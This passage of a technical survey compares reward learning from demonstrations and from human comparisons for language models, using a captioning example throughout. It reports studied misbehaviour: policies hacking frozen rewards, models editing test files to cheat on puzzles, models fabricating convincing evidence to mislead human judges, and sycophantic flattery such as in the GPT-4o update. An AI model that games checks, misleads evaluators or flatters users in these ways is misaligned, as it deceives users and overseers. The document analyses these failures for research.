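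In practice, developers break that tie by assuming that annotators are trying to write good captions. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a *normative assumption*, which observation alone cannot supply. It is uncontroversial for captions, but the assumption that people's errors are random is much less safe. If most annotators take the same shortcut, a method based on random errors will treat the shortcut as a preference.

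Learning from comparisons also requires a normative assumption, but a weaker one. The developer has to assume that raters tend to pick the better caption when they see both, but not that they would have thought of it or bothered to write it themselves. Raters can still share a bias, such as a preference for longer text, and a reward model will learn that bias too.

*Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) describes a hopeful scenario in which a few labelled examples of biases are enough for an algorithm to interpret what people have written about preferences and mistakes. In a pessimistic scenario, preferences and mistakes are so entangled that the algorithm goes wrong whenever it goes beyond the labelled examples. Language models have since been trained on much of that writing and can often explain why a caption is careless, which makes the hopeful scenario more plausible for simple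 tasks.

In a comment on Armstrong's post, Sammy Martin suggests using what people do and what they approve of as two sources of evidence with different biases. If the same people write vague captions 40 per cent of the time but choose them in only 20 per cent of comparisons, their preferences presumably haven't changed, so part of the difference must come from how they write or how they judge. Exposing such biases is a better reason to collect both kinds of data than any ambiguity in the mathematics. But the difference does not show which figure is closer to what people want. They may have written hastily, or been too impressed by detail when comparing captions. Martin accepts that a developer would still need some explicit information about what counts as a bias.

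### Why learning a reward can help without new data

Learning a reward adds no data, and Swamy and colleagues make this objection precise for demonstrations. They consider a method that ranks each demonstration above the policy's own output for the same input. If the method scores outputs by the policy's log-probability and uses a linear loss, its average update is

E[∇ log π(y|x)] over the demonstrations − E[∇ log π(y|x)] over the policy's samples.

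The first term is the update for supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The second is always zero, because the policy's probabilities sum to one whatever its parameters are, so sampling from the policy does not change the update on average. This shows that contrasting demonstrations with the policy's outputs is not enough to improve on SFT, though the result does not cover Zeng and colleagues' method, which fits a separate reward model.

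Their experiments used comparisons of Reddit summaries and the Pythia family of language models. To isolate the effect of the reward model, they used direct preference optimisation (DPO) throughout. They trained one policy directly on the human comparisons. For the other, they trained a reward model on the same comparisons, used it to rank 25 of the policy's own summaries for each post, and trained the policy on the best and worst. Both policies took the same number of training steps. The policy trained with the reward model had a higher win rate, by a roughly constant 10 to 12 percentage points across different fractions of the data. Using a reward model also improved a policy that had already been trained with DPO on the same human comparisons.

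Swamy and colleagues tried to explain the gap in several ways:

- Extra samples might make the training problem easier to solve, even if they add no information. Nearly tripling the number of posts used for sampling barely changed the result.
- Reward models might make better use of varied data. When all the comparisons came from the SFT model's own summaries, a reward model still improved the policy that had trained with DPO.
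- Reward models might cope better with unfamiliar outputs. They did, but they were also more accurate on new comparisons of the familiar kind, which itself needs explaining.

The remaining explanation was that judging is simpler than writing. A policy has to choose each token based on what could follow it. To decide whether "Two children" should continue with "sit" or "wait", it has to estimate how good the captions that begin each way would be. A judge only has to score the finished caption. DPO does not avoid the harder problem, because its reward is a sum of the policy's own token scores.

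This explanation predicts that the advantage will disappear when judging is as hard as writing. The researchers first tested this with two-word summaries, which need almost no planning, and the reward model improved the win rate by at most about 1 percentage point. They then replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in order, with the human reference. Judging summaries by ROUGE-L requires knowing the reference, and a writer who knew the reference could copy it. In this test, the reward model gave no improvement.

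The two-word result could also mean that little was left to improve, but that does not explain the ROUGE-L result, because further direct training still raised the score slightly. Both tests support the hypothesis, but they used one task and fairly small models, and GPT-4o supplied the preferences and the verdicts for the two-word summaries.

Captions of about ten words are longer than the two-word summaries but shorter than the usual ones, so under the hypothesis a reward model should help with captions, but probably less than with the usual summaries. It should also do more to reduce false captions than to improve vague ones, because an invented bus stop is easy to notice, while deciding whether a caption has left out the most important thing in the photograph is closer to writing the caption oneself.

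The hypothesis gives less reason for optimism about rewards that measure only resemblance to reference captions. A program that has the references can compute the resemblance exactly, but a reward model that is given only the photograph would have to predict what the annotators wrote, which SFT already trains the policy to do.

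## How rewards learned from demonstrations fail

If every reference caption ends with a full stop and the policy never writes one, a discriminator can perfectly separate the two sets of captions by checking the last character. In the porch example, the references are 60 per cent A (specific) and 40 per cent B (vague), while the starting model writes A, B and the false caption C with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. A discriminator that used only content would be right at most 70 per cent of the time on an equal mix of reference and model captions. One that checks for the full stop is always right, so also learning what the photograph shows would not improve its accuracy. Used as a reward, it would score "Two children wait at a bus stop." higher than "Two children sit on a porch with backpacks", and the policy would learn to add full stops.

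The discriminator is trained to tell who wrote a text, so it can give high rewards to bad text. *Limitation Learning* (2025) reports this in a dialogue model trained with GAIL. The replies with the highest reward consisted of a word and a question mark, and some nonsensical sequences also scored highly. The replies with the lowest reward were question marks alone.

*Right in the Right Way* trained a model to repair faulty programs, using 22,000 repairs by human programmers as demonstrations. People usually fix a bug by changing a few tokens. A policy trained only on the discriminator's reward learned to make small changes too, but its repairs passed the tests no more often than before. When repairs also had to pass the tests to earn the reward, accuracy rose from 50 to 65 per cent and the changes stayed small. Every demonstration shows the size of the change, but the discriminator has to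 infer whether the repaired program is correct.

One remedy is to hide the misleading cues from the discriminator. In the same paper, a discriminator that read whole stories relied heavily on their length, and the length of the policy's stories swung widely during training. Training was steadier when the discriminator read only another language model's short descriptions of each story's plot, style and tone. For captions, a developer could show the discriminator only a list of the things each caption names, which would leave out the full stop. But the developer must know in advance which properties matter.

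### Which outputs to compare

Sun and van der Schaar (2024), in *InverseRLignment*, tried to fix this problem by choosing different training examples. They first considered both directions of the KL divergence between the demonstrations and the policy. Minimising the forward KL amounts to supervised fine-tuning (SFT), because the only term that training can change is the log-probability of the demonstrations. The reverse KL is harder to minimise because it depends on the unknown probability that a demonstrator would write each text the policy produces. A discriminator can be used to estimate this probability, as in AIRL.

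The usual next step is to keep retraining the discriminator as the policy changes. To avoid the computation and instability this involves, Sun and van der Schaar trained a reward model just once to separate positive examples from negative ones. They compared three ways to choose the examples.

| Name | Positive examples | Negative examples | Authorship cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Init-Demo | demonstrations | starting model's outputs | strong |
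| SFT-Demo | demonstrations | SFT model's outputs | stronger |
| Init-SFT | SFT model's outputs | starting model's outputs | weak |

SFT-Demo has the strongest cue because SFT has already closed much of the quality gap, so the remaining differences are mostly the demonstrator's habits of wording and format. In Init-SFT, both sets of examples come from the same network, before and after fine-tuning on the demonstrations.

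Init-SFT does not remove every cue. SFT would teach the captioning model to write full stops, so an Init-SFT reward would still favour them. This is harmless if the reward is used to choose among the SFT model's outputs, because they all end with a full stop.

The experiments used the Harmless and Helpful parts of a public dataset of conversations from Anthropic. GPT-4 wrote the demonstrations. The policy was GPT-2 for Harmless and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model for Helpful. Init-SFT scored best of the three choices when separate, publicly available reward models evaluated the results. Sun and van der Schaar then used Init-SFT for best-of-N sampling from the SFT model and compared it with best-of-N using a reward model trained on the dataset's comparisons. GPT-4 judged each pair of replies twice, once in each order, and a reply won only if GPT-4 chose it both times.

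| | Harmless: win / tie / loss | Helpful: win / tie / loss |
|---|---|---|
| demonstration reward against comparison reward | 42 / 35 / 23 | 32 / 30 / 38 |
| demonstration reward against SFT alone | 68 / 15 / 18 | 93 / 4 / 3 |
| comparison reward against SFT alone | 49 / 26 / 25 | 94 / 4 / 2 |

The figures are percentages. The reward learned from demonstrations did clearly better on harmlessness and slightly worse on helpfulness than the reward learned from comparisons. This is a strong result for demonstrations, but GPT-4 both wrote the demonstrations and judged the replies, so it may have favoured replies that resembled its own. The training data also differed in quality, because the comparisons were between replies from models older and weaker than GPT-4. Both policies were small even by 2024 standards, so the result may not hold for models whose outputs are already close to the demonstrator's.

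### Labelling by answer instead of author

*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* attacks the authorship cue more directly. Its method, R-AIRL, trains a discriminator on written-out reasoning, but puts both authors' work on both sides:

- The positive examples are the expert's reasoning, plus any reasoning by the policy that reaches the same final answer as the expert's.
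- The negative examples are the policy's reasoning when it reaches a different answer, plus copies of the expert's reasoning with errors added.

For school mathematics, a program added the errors by flipping plus and minus signs, changing numbers or swapping the final answer with an earlier figure. For the other subjects, a language model wrote plausible arguments for wrong answers. A discriminator that recognised only the expert's style would misclassify all the corrupted copies.

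In an ablation on a 3-billion-parameter model, the trained policy solved 31 per cent of the mathematics problems when the discriminator simply separated the expert's reasoning from the policy's. Sorting the policy's reasoning by its answers raised this to 56 per cent. Adding corrupted copies made little further difference to the policy, but it increased the gain from using the reward to pick the best of 16 attempts from 8 points to as much as 18. Over the whole series of changes, the correlation between reward and correctness rose from 0.18 to 0.54. The correlation between reward and formatting fell from 0.28 to 0.11 but did not disappear.

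In the main tests, training with a reward given once, at the end of the reasoning, beat SFT in seven of nine combinations of model and subject. On mathematics, it raised scores by about 14 to 16 points over SFT, to within about 3 points of training with an automatic checker. On general knowledge and medicine, two of the three models gained less than 2 points, and the third, Llama 3.1, did worse than after SFT.

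Some of the method's most impressive results need qualifying. One model trained with a separate reward for each token solved 38 per cent of the mathematics problems, compared with 70 per cent after SFT. The largest gain from using the reward to choose among answers was 17.4 percentage points, but it came from this weaker model and raised its score only to 56 per cent. The reward located deliberately planted errors with 86.1 per cent accuracy, but any guess within seven tokens of the error counted as correct, and random guessing would have scored about 56 per cent.

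R-AIRL works because final answers are easy to compare, which makes the expert's answers almost as useful as an answer key. Captions have no final answer, but a developer could still corrupt the references, for example by changing only "on a porch" to "at a bus stop". This would teach a discriminator to penalize invented details regardless of who wrote the caption. Deciding which of the policy's own captions should count as positive examples is harder, and would probably require someone to judge them.

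### Unstable training

Adversarial training optimizes the policy for a reward that changes whenever the policy does. This can make training unstable, as Wulfmeier and colleagues found with GAIL on PaLM2. Freezing the discriminator, as Sun and van der Schaar did, is the simplest way to keep the reward fixed. This can work for best-of-N, where the candidates all come from an unchanged model, but it is riskier when the policy trains on the reward.

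Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested this risk with their method GAD in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*. The demonstrations were about 200,000 replies by GPT-5-Chat to prompts from a public chatbot site. With a frozen discriminator, the policy began exploiting the reward after about 300 training steps and wrote replies of up to 1,300 tokens, while GPT-5-Chat's replies to the test prompts averaged 329. When the discriminator kept training alongside the policy, they saw no reward hacking throughout the run.

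Retraining did not entirely remove the drift towards longer text. The 7-billion-parameter policy trained with GAD averaged 414 tokens on the same prompts, compared with 345 before training and 320 after SFT. The researchers chose each final model from checkpoints with replies of acceptable length, so the published scores exclude any checkpoints where the drift went too far.

The two networks also have to be well matched. A discriminator that can always tell the policy's replies from the demonstrations gives the policy little signal about which replies are better. Ye and colleagues therefore gave both networks preliminary training. The 7-billion-parameter policy then scored 50.8 on a scale where 50 means parity with a reference answer. When the discriminator did not get this training, the policy scored 49.0, slightly below the 49.2 from SFT alone. Using a larger discriminator did not help.

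A discriminator that keeps training can also forget earlier errors. Suppose the captioning policy no longer invents bus stops but starts writing captions that are too short. The latest negative examples are all short captions, so nothing in training maintains the penalty for inventing things, and the policy may start inventing bus stops again. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by drawing half of each discriminator batch from a pool of 4,096 recent comparisons, which covers about 16 training steps. The policy still trains only on new outputs.

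The method scored higher than GAD in all 24 combinations of two policies, three AI judges and four sets of prompts, by 1 to 2 points on average on a similar scale. In one training run, the discriminator's accuracy dipped below chance once rather than six times. The improvement is small, but it requires no extra discriminator training.

Another source of instability is the formula that turns the discriminator's output into a reward. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Chirra, Teoh et al., 2025) compares several such formulas. Let ℓ = log(p_demo/π), which is positive for things the demonstrators do more often than the policy does. The table gives the reward when the demonstrators do something 0.14 times as often as the policy (ℓ = −2), equally often (ℓ = 0), or 7.4 times as often (ℓ = 2).

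| Method | Reward | ℓ = −2 | ℓ = 0 | ℓ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIRL | ℓ | −2.00 | 0 | 2.00 |
| GAIL | log(1 + exp(ℓ)) | 0.13 | 0.69 | 2.13 |
| GAIL, log D version | −log(1 + exp(−ℓ)) | −2.13 | −0.69 | −0.13 |
| FAIRL | −ℓ · exp(ℓ) | 0.27 | 0 | −14.78 |
| DAIL | ½ σ(ℓ) · (tanh(ℓ) + 1) | 0.002 | 0.25 | 0.86 |

FAIRL aims to minimise the forward KL divergence, but its penalties grow exponentially, and it did badly in both sets of tests. AIRL and the log D version of GAIL did poorly on simple arcade games, probably because their rewards are mostly negative, which encourages the policy to end the game early. The researchers developed their own method, DAIL, by having a language model propose new reward formulas, training a policy with each, and keeping the formulas whose policies behaved most like the expert. The winning formula keeps rewards between 0 and 1 and gives almost no reward for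 behaviour that looks random.

DAIL did better than the older formulas on most measures, in both simulated robotics and games. But Chirra and colleagues did not test it on text, and GAIL still did better under two of five ways of regularising the discriminator. *Right in the Right Way* also bounds the reward, by using D itself, and reports that engineering effort reduced instability but did not eliminate it.

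### A signal that fades

Even a perfect discriminator becomes less useful as the policy improves. Ma and colleagues prove that the best possible reward for a discriminator trained on pairs is log(p_demo/π) plus a constant for each input. When the policy matches the demonstrators, this reward is the same for every output for a given input.

For the porch photograph, A's reward is initially 1.32 higher than B's. Once the policy writes A 58 per cent of the time and B 42 per cent, the difference is only 0.08, and the best possible discriminator is right 51 per cent of the time. Errors in the discriminator's scores could easily be larger than the remaining difference in reward.

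The training algorithm can make this worse. GAD and R-AIRL both use *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which samples several outputs for each input, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The division scales up small differences, so when the real differences have almost gone, the policy may train mainly on the discriminator's errors, at nearly full strength.

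A fading signal is acceptable if the goal is only to match the demonstrators, since training has then succeeded. It is a problem for anyone who wants to keep the reward, because a discriminator that gives all the policy's outputs the same score cannot pick the best of them. Success is also hard to tell from failure, because discriminator accuracy near 50 per cent may mean either that the policy has matched the demonstrators or that the discriminator has stopped working. The R-AIRL experiments included runs in which the learned reward rose, or the discriminator's accuracy fell, with no lasting improvement in the policy's answers. Developers therefore need a separate measure of quality, which may not exist for captions or poems.

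Keeping old outputs among the negatives preserves some of the signal but biases it. Suppose the policy already matches the references, but half of the negatives still come from the starting model. The best possible reward then scores A 0.52 higher than B, even though the policy already writes both as often as people do, so training would make B too rare. Ma and colleagues' pool holds only recent outputs, which should keep this bias small. R-AIRL's labels offer a more lasting solution because correct and incorrect answers still differ however closely the policy's style matches the expert's.

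### Collapse onto a few outputs

A policy that minimises the reverse KL can leave out much of what demonstrators write. Ye and colleagues show this with a toy problem in which the teacher's distribution over ten outputs has several peaks, but the student can represent only one. SFT spreads the student's probability over all ten outputs, including ones the teacher rarely produces, whereas GAD concentrates it on a peak that the student can reach.

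Sun and van der Schaar regard this narrower coverage as an advantage for a chat assistant, which gives each user one reply. SFT's broader coverage can indeed be a disadvantage. Their SFT model fell short of GPT-4 on the Helpful task, where good replies vary widely, and best-of-N improved it greatly. But GPT-4 and GPT-4o judged the replies to each prompt individually in these experiments, so a model that lost most of its variety could still have scored well. Losing variety would be a real disadvantage for captions and poems.

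Once a policy has collapsed, the discriminator may be unable to correct it. Suppose the policy always writes A for the porch photograph. A perfect discriminator would give A a reward of ln 0.6, or −0.51, because the policy overuses it, and would give B an extremely high reward. But the policy never writes B, so it never receives that reward. With GRPO, every caption in the group is A, so every reward equals the average and the photograph contributes nothing to the training update apart from any KL penalty.

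The discriminator can help earlier, while the policy still produces some variety. *Right in the Right Way* points out that when the policy does something suspiciously often, it becomes evidence that a model wrote the text, so the reward for it falls. Starting from an SFT model also helps, because that model still writes B often enough to be rewarded for it, as does a KL penalty towards that model.

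### The demonstrators' own flaws

A reward for matching the demonstrators also trains the policy to reproduce their faults. Suppose annotators write caption A 60 per cent of the time and the vaguer caption B 40 per cent, while the policy has improved on them and writes A 90 per cent of the time and B 10 per cent. The reward log(p_demo/π), where p_demo is the annotators' probability of writing a caption and π is the policy's, is then −0.41 for A and 1.39 for B, so further training pushes the policy back towards vague captions.

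The same mechanism can limit a fault that is rare in the demonstrations. *Right in the Right Way* tested this with arithmetic puzzles in which the model submits both a program and the file that tests it, so it can cheat by editing the tests. About 10 per cent of the demonstrations from OpenAI's o4-mini cheated. Policies trained with SFT and then on the test results alone cheated more than 96 per cent of the time, even with a KL penalty. When training also used a discriminator, the policy cheated about 1 per cent of the time, and the share of puzzles it solved without cheating rose from 20 to 60 per cent.

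If demonstrators cheat 10 per cent of the time and a policy cheats half the time, a perfect discriminator gives cheating a D (the probability that a sample came from a demonstrator) of 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5), or 0.17, and honest work a D of 0.64. If the policy's cheating rate fell to 10 per cent, both values would be 0.5, and the discriminator would no longer discourage cheating. The actual policy cheated less often than the demonstrators, but this calculation gives no reason to expect the same elsewhere, and a fault that most demonstrators share would get no penalty.

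T-REX, which Daniel Brown, Wonjoon Goo and colleagues introduced in 2019, is the best-known reply to the common view that an imitator cannot outperform its demonstrators. It fits a reward that agrees with a ranking of demonstrations from worst to best, then trains a policy to maximise that reward, which may be higher for behaviour that no demonstrator showed. Suppose the demonstrations are captions that correctly name one, two or three things in a photograph, and captions that name more are ranked higher. A reward model that learns this pattern will score a caption naming four things above every demonstration.

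The same ranking also fits the rule that longer captions are better, and a policy trained on that rule would produce rambling captions. Extrapolation therefore makes it more important that the reward has learned the right pattern. T-REX also partly supports the sceptics, because a ranking is a set of comparisons. Sun and van der Schaar themselves list it among preference-based methods. It shows how to surpass demonstrators when someone has ranked the demonstrations, but a plain set of reference captions includes no ranking.

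Sun and van der Schaar try to rank outputs without collecting human preferences by assuming that the SFT model's outputs are better than the starting model's. Their Init-SFT reward favors outputs that go further in the direction of that improvement. On the Harmless task, a separate reward model gave GPT-4's demonstrations an average score of 1.70 and the SFT model 1.79. Using the Init-SFT reward to choose the best of 10 outputs raised the score to 2.17, and the best of 50 to 2.33. SPIN, which repeatedly uses DPO to train the policy to favor the demonstrations over its own outputs, stayed between 1.75 and 1.77. Sun and van der Schaar argue that the demonstrations set an upper limit on SPIN's performance because it always treats them as the better outputs.

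These scores are weaker evidence than they seem that the student surpassed its teacher. The SFT model had already outscored GPT-4, which refused some of the test prompts. Best-of-50 also had 50 attempts at each reply, while SPIN had one. Ye and colleagues' largest policy likewise outscored its teacher, GPT-5-Chat, by 52.1 to 51.7. But its replies were a third longer, and AI judges often favour longer replies.

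The assumption behind Init-SFT can also be false. When *Right in the Right Way* used SFT to train a model on human-written stories, its stories became less coherent, fell into repetitive loops and won fewer comparisons than the original model's. An Init-SFT reward built from those two models would have scored the worse stories higher.

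## How rewards learned from comparisons fail

A reward learned from comparisons avoids the main weakness of a discriminator, because a rater comparing two of the policy's own captions has no reason to reward signs of who wrote them. But the learned reward is estimated from limited data and can be badly wrong about captions that raters have never seen.

Suppose the starting model also writes a caption E once in 1,000 attempts. E is long and describes the two children in the photograph, but it adds a dog, a school bus and a waving mother that aren't there. Raters would put E one point below the false caption C, so E's true value is −1. But no rater has seen E, and longer captions have usually won, so the reward model gives it 6. The other captions keep the rewards that the raters' votes implied: 3.58 for A (specific), 2.20 for B (vague) and 0 for C.

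| β | Share of E | Average learned reward | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| starting model | 0.1% | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 0.7% | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 3% | 3.1 | 2.8 |
| 0.5 | 35% | 4.3 | 1.8 |
| 0.25 | 99% | 6.0 | −0.9 |

As the KL penalty weakens, the learned reward keeps rising, while the true value rises and then falls. Researchers call this *over-optimisation*. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a similar example in which the faulty reward still correlates with quality on the starting model's outputs. A test on ordinary captions could therefore miss the fault.

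### Over-optimisation

Measuring this effect with people would take a huge number of judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human judges with a fixed "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, which labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of those labels. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked the gold model's score.

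The gold score rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gain in gold score followed

d · (a − b · d) for best-of-N, and d · (a − b · log d) for reinforcement learning,

where a and b depend on the proxy. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = a/2b, and at twice that distance the whole gain has gone. The researchers chose this formula using values of N up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000.

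Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were little better than chance. Like stopping training early, the KL penalty limited how far the policy moved but did not improve the gold score at a given distance, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their training settings.

The fall requires errors that favour bad outputs, as with caption E. Random noise only slows progress. If the proxy equals the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance, each extra point of proxy reward brings half a point of gold reward on average. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) concludes that errors among the highest-scoring outputs cause most of the damage, and that a reward model that ranks only the top 10 per cent correctly can do nearly as well as a perfect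 one. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) adds that an imperfect reward need not produce a rise and fall, since some errors, such as adding a constant to every score, do no harm.

The pattern persists with newer models. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. They also proved, for a simplified model with normally distributed rewards, that the gain cannot exceed

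σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM))),

where σ is the spread of the true rewards, K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the chance that a given output is relevant to a given prompt. With p = 1 and no limit on K, going from 1,000 comparisons to 1,000,000 raises this ceiling by only 38 per cent. The formula also suggests that developers should let the policy drift further only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

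The best gold scores in the experiments grew roughly as the square root of log M, even when a third of the labels contradicted the gold score. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted almost as well, so the steeply diminishing returns are more certain than the exact formula. Aouad and colleagues only selected or reweighted samples from an unchanged model. They left tests with human raters and trained policies to later work.

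Over-optimisation can occur without a separate reward model. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), direct preference optimisation (DPO) degrades in a similar way as the policy moves further from its starting point. Over-optimisation can also occur without comparisons. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a policy trained on scores from grading checklists. On unfamiliar medical questions, its score on a separate gold standard peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then declined, while the training measure rose to 72 per cent.

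### Length and agreement

A reward model can also fail by accurately learning raters' habits, including their preference for longer text. Sun and van der Schaar note that evaluators now often adjust for length. This makes the evaluation fairer, but the policy will keep producing longer answers unless the training reward changes too.

Agreement is harder to correct for. Suppose a user uploads the porch photograph and asks for a caption for "my children at the bus stop". The model can go along with the mistake, which researchers call *sycophancy*, or point it out. If the starting model goes along with it 20 per cent of the time and the learned reward is one point higher for doing so, the policy will go along with it 40 per cent of the time at β = 1 and 65 per cent at β = 0.5.

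Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove that under a strong KL penalty, training makes a model more sycophantic if replies that agree with a user's false belief get more reward on average than replies that correct it, and less sycophantic if the corrections get more. They trace this difference in reward to raters' choices between the two kinds of reply. Under a weaker penalty, a few agreeing replies with very high rewards can make the model more sycophantic even if corrections get more reward on average.

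To see how common the problem is, they took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. They then scored the replies with public reward models. The agreeing replies got the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. Optimising the learned reward with best-of-N sampling made the model more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the rest.

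Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward for replies that agree with the user when the user is wrong. The penalty is just large enough to keep agreement at the starting model's level. In the bus stop example, it would be one point. They prove that this method changes the policy less than any other way of preventing an increase in agreement, but they did not train a model with it. The method also needs a reliable detector of agreement, and the policy might learn to agree in ways the detector misses.

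OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, because it made the model sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began restoring the previous version three days later.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI attributes the problem to a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably added to the problem because users sometimes favour agreeable replies. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company says it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

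The checks before release relied partly on the same kind of approval. Automatic evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no test measured sycophancy specifically, and OpenAI released the update based on the users' response. The account includes no experiment that separates the causes, so readers cannot tell from it how much the ratings contributed.

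### Convincing and wrong

Raters may also reward an answer for sounding right when they cannot check it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens and with programming problems. They started with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) of policies with about 7 billion parameters. For the passage questions, they then trained the policies using one of two reward models, one learned from people's judgements of similar arguments and the other from general chatbot comparisons. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had found that people check programs with a few simple tests.

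The researchers then gave 35 experienced readers three minutes per passage question and 10 computing students ten minutes per program.

| Reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers approved, before | Wrong answers approved, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| passages, task-specific | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| passages, general | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| programming | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

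Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. The trained models invented more convincing evidence for wrong answers and wrote incorrect programs that were harder to read but passed the students' own tests. The students spent slightly longer on these programs than on the earlier ones and still made more mistakes. When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often, which suggests that the reward was the cause.

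In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, however, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the experiment's code and found serious faults. The training program cut the passages so short that 86 to 88 per cent of the questions became unanswerable, and the reward models never saw the passages. Neither the policy nor the reward model could usually tell which answer was right, so sounding persuasive was almost the only way to earn more reward.

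They reran the general-reward version with full passages and a newer model, and accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not rerun the other two versions or repeat the study with people. The original experiment is therefore good evidence that a policy becomes more persuasive when the reward cannot depend on the truth, but poor evidence that ordinary RLHF has this effect. So a reward model for captions must receive the photograph as input, and raters need enough time to look at it.

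### Loss of variety

In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) compared SFT with RLHF on summarizing Reddit posts and following general instructions, using 7-billion-parameter models. They sampled 16 outputs for each of 500 inputs and measured how much the outputs varied in wording and meaning, and how often they contradicted or implied one another.

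With GPT-4 as the judge, the RLHF models did better than the SFT models, including on unfamiliar inputs, such as news articles given to a summariser trained on Reddit posts. But the RLHF models' outputs for the same input were substantially less varied, and on some measures their outputs for different inputs were also more alike.

The summarisation model used a KL penalty with a weight of β = 0.05, which is low enough for small errors in the reward to destroy variety. Like Korbak and colleagues, *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes collapse to the objective itself, and it adds that collapse persists even with careful tuning. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds that a KL penalty preserves variety if the starting model is reasonably capable, but lowers training accuracy somewhat.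 *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) likewise finds that the penalty prevents collapse onto a single answer, but does not make the policy more varied. These findings are compatible because the weight of a KL penalty limits how much variety it preserves, and developers who want high rewards choose a low weight.

Raters' tastes may contribute as well. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that annotators favour text that a language model already finds likely, even when the alternatives are equally correct. Suppose this *typicality bias* adds α · log π0(y|x) to the reward, on top of the caption's quality q. The best policy is then

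π(y|x) ∝ π0(y|x)^(1 + α/β) · exp(q(x, y)/β).

With α = 0.1 and β = 0.05, the exponent on π0 is 3. If the starting model writes two equally good captions in a 2:1 ratio, the trained policy writes them in an 8:1 ratio. Collecting more comparisons would not help, because the reward model has correctly learned what raters prefer.

Comparisons are not always the main cause of lost variety. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured how much outputs varied in meaning at each stage of training for two versions of Olmo 3. The Think version reasons at length before answering, and the Instruct version answers directly. The table gives changes as percentages of the original model's variety, averaged over 15 tasks.

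| | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |

SFT removed the most variety from both Think and Instruct. Karouzos and colleagues link Think's larger loss to its demonstrations, which came from only two teacher models, whereas Instruct learned from a broader mixture. But Instruct's SFT began from the Think model after Think's own SFT, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the demonstrations. Most of the DPO pairs came from delta learning, so the experiment does not test the effect of human raters' tastes either. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites the opposite finding for other models, that SFT preserved variety and DPO reduced it.

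Some of the lost variety consists of errors. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, 38 per cent of the loss remained on a set of programming problems and 83 per cent on a test of following exact instructions. For captions, losing C would be an improvement, but losing B or D would not.

Several remedies are meant to restore variety without lowering quality. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) adds a reward for exploring less familiar word choices, and reports more variety than ordinary RLHF at similar quality. It also notes that replacing the usual KL penalty with the forward KL increases variety but lowers quality. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes *verbalized sampling*, which needs no training. The user asks the model for, say, five captions with a probability for each, and a program picks one at random according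 to those probabilities.

### Raters who want different things

Suppose 60 per cent of raters want detailed captions and always choose A, while 40 per cent want short ones and always choose B. A reward model trained on these votes without rater identities would score A higher than B by ln(60/40), or about 0.41. The same votes could come from raters who all slightly prefer A, in which case always writing A would do almost no harm. With two groups, it would give 40 per cent of people a caption they do not want.

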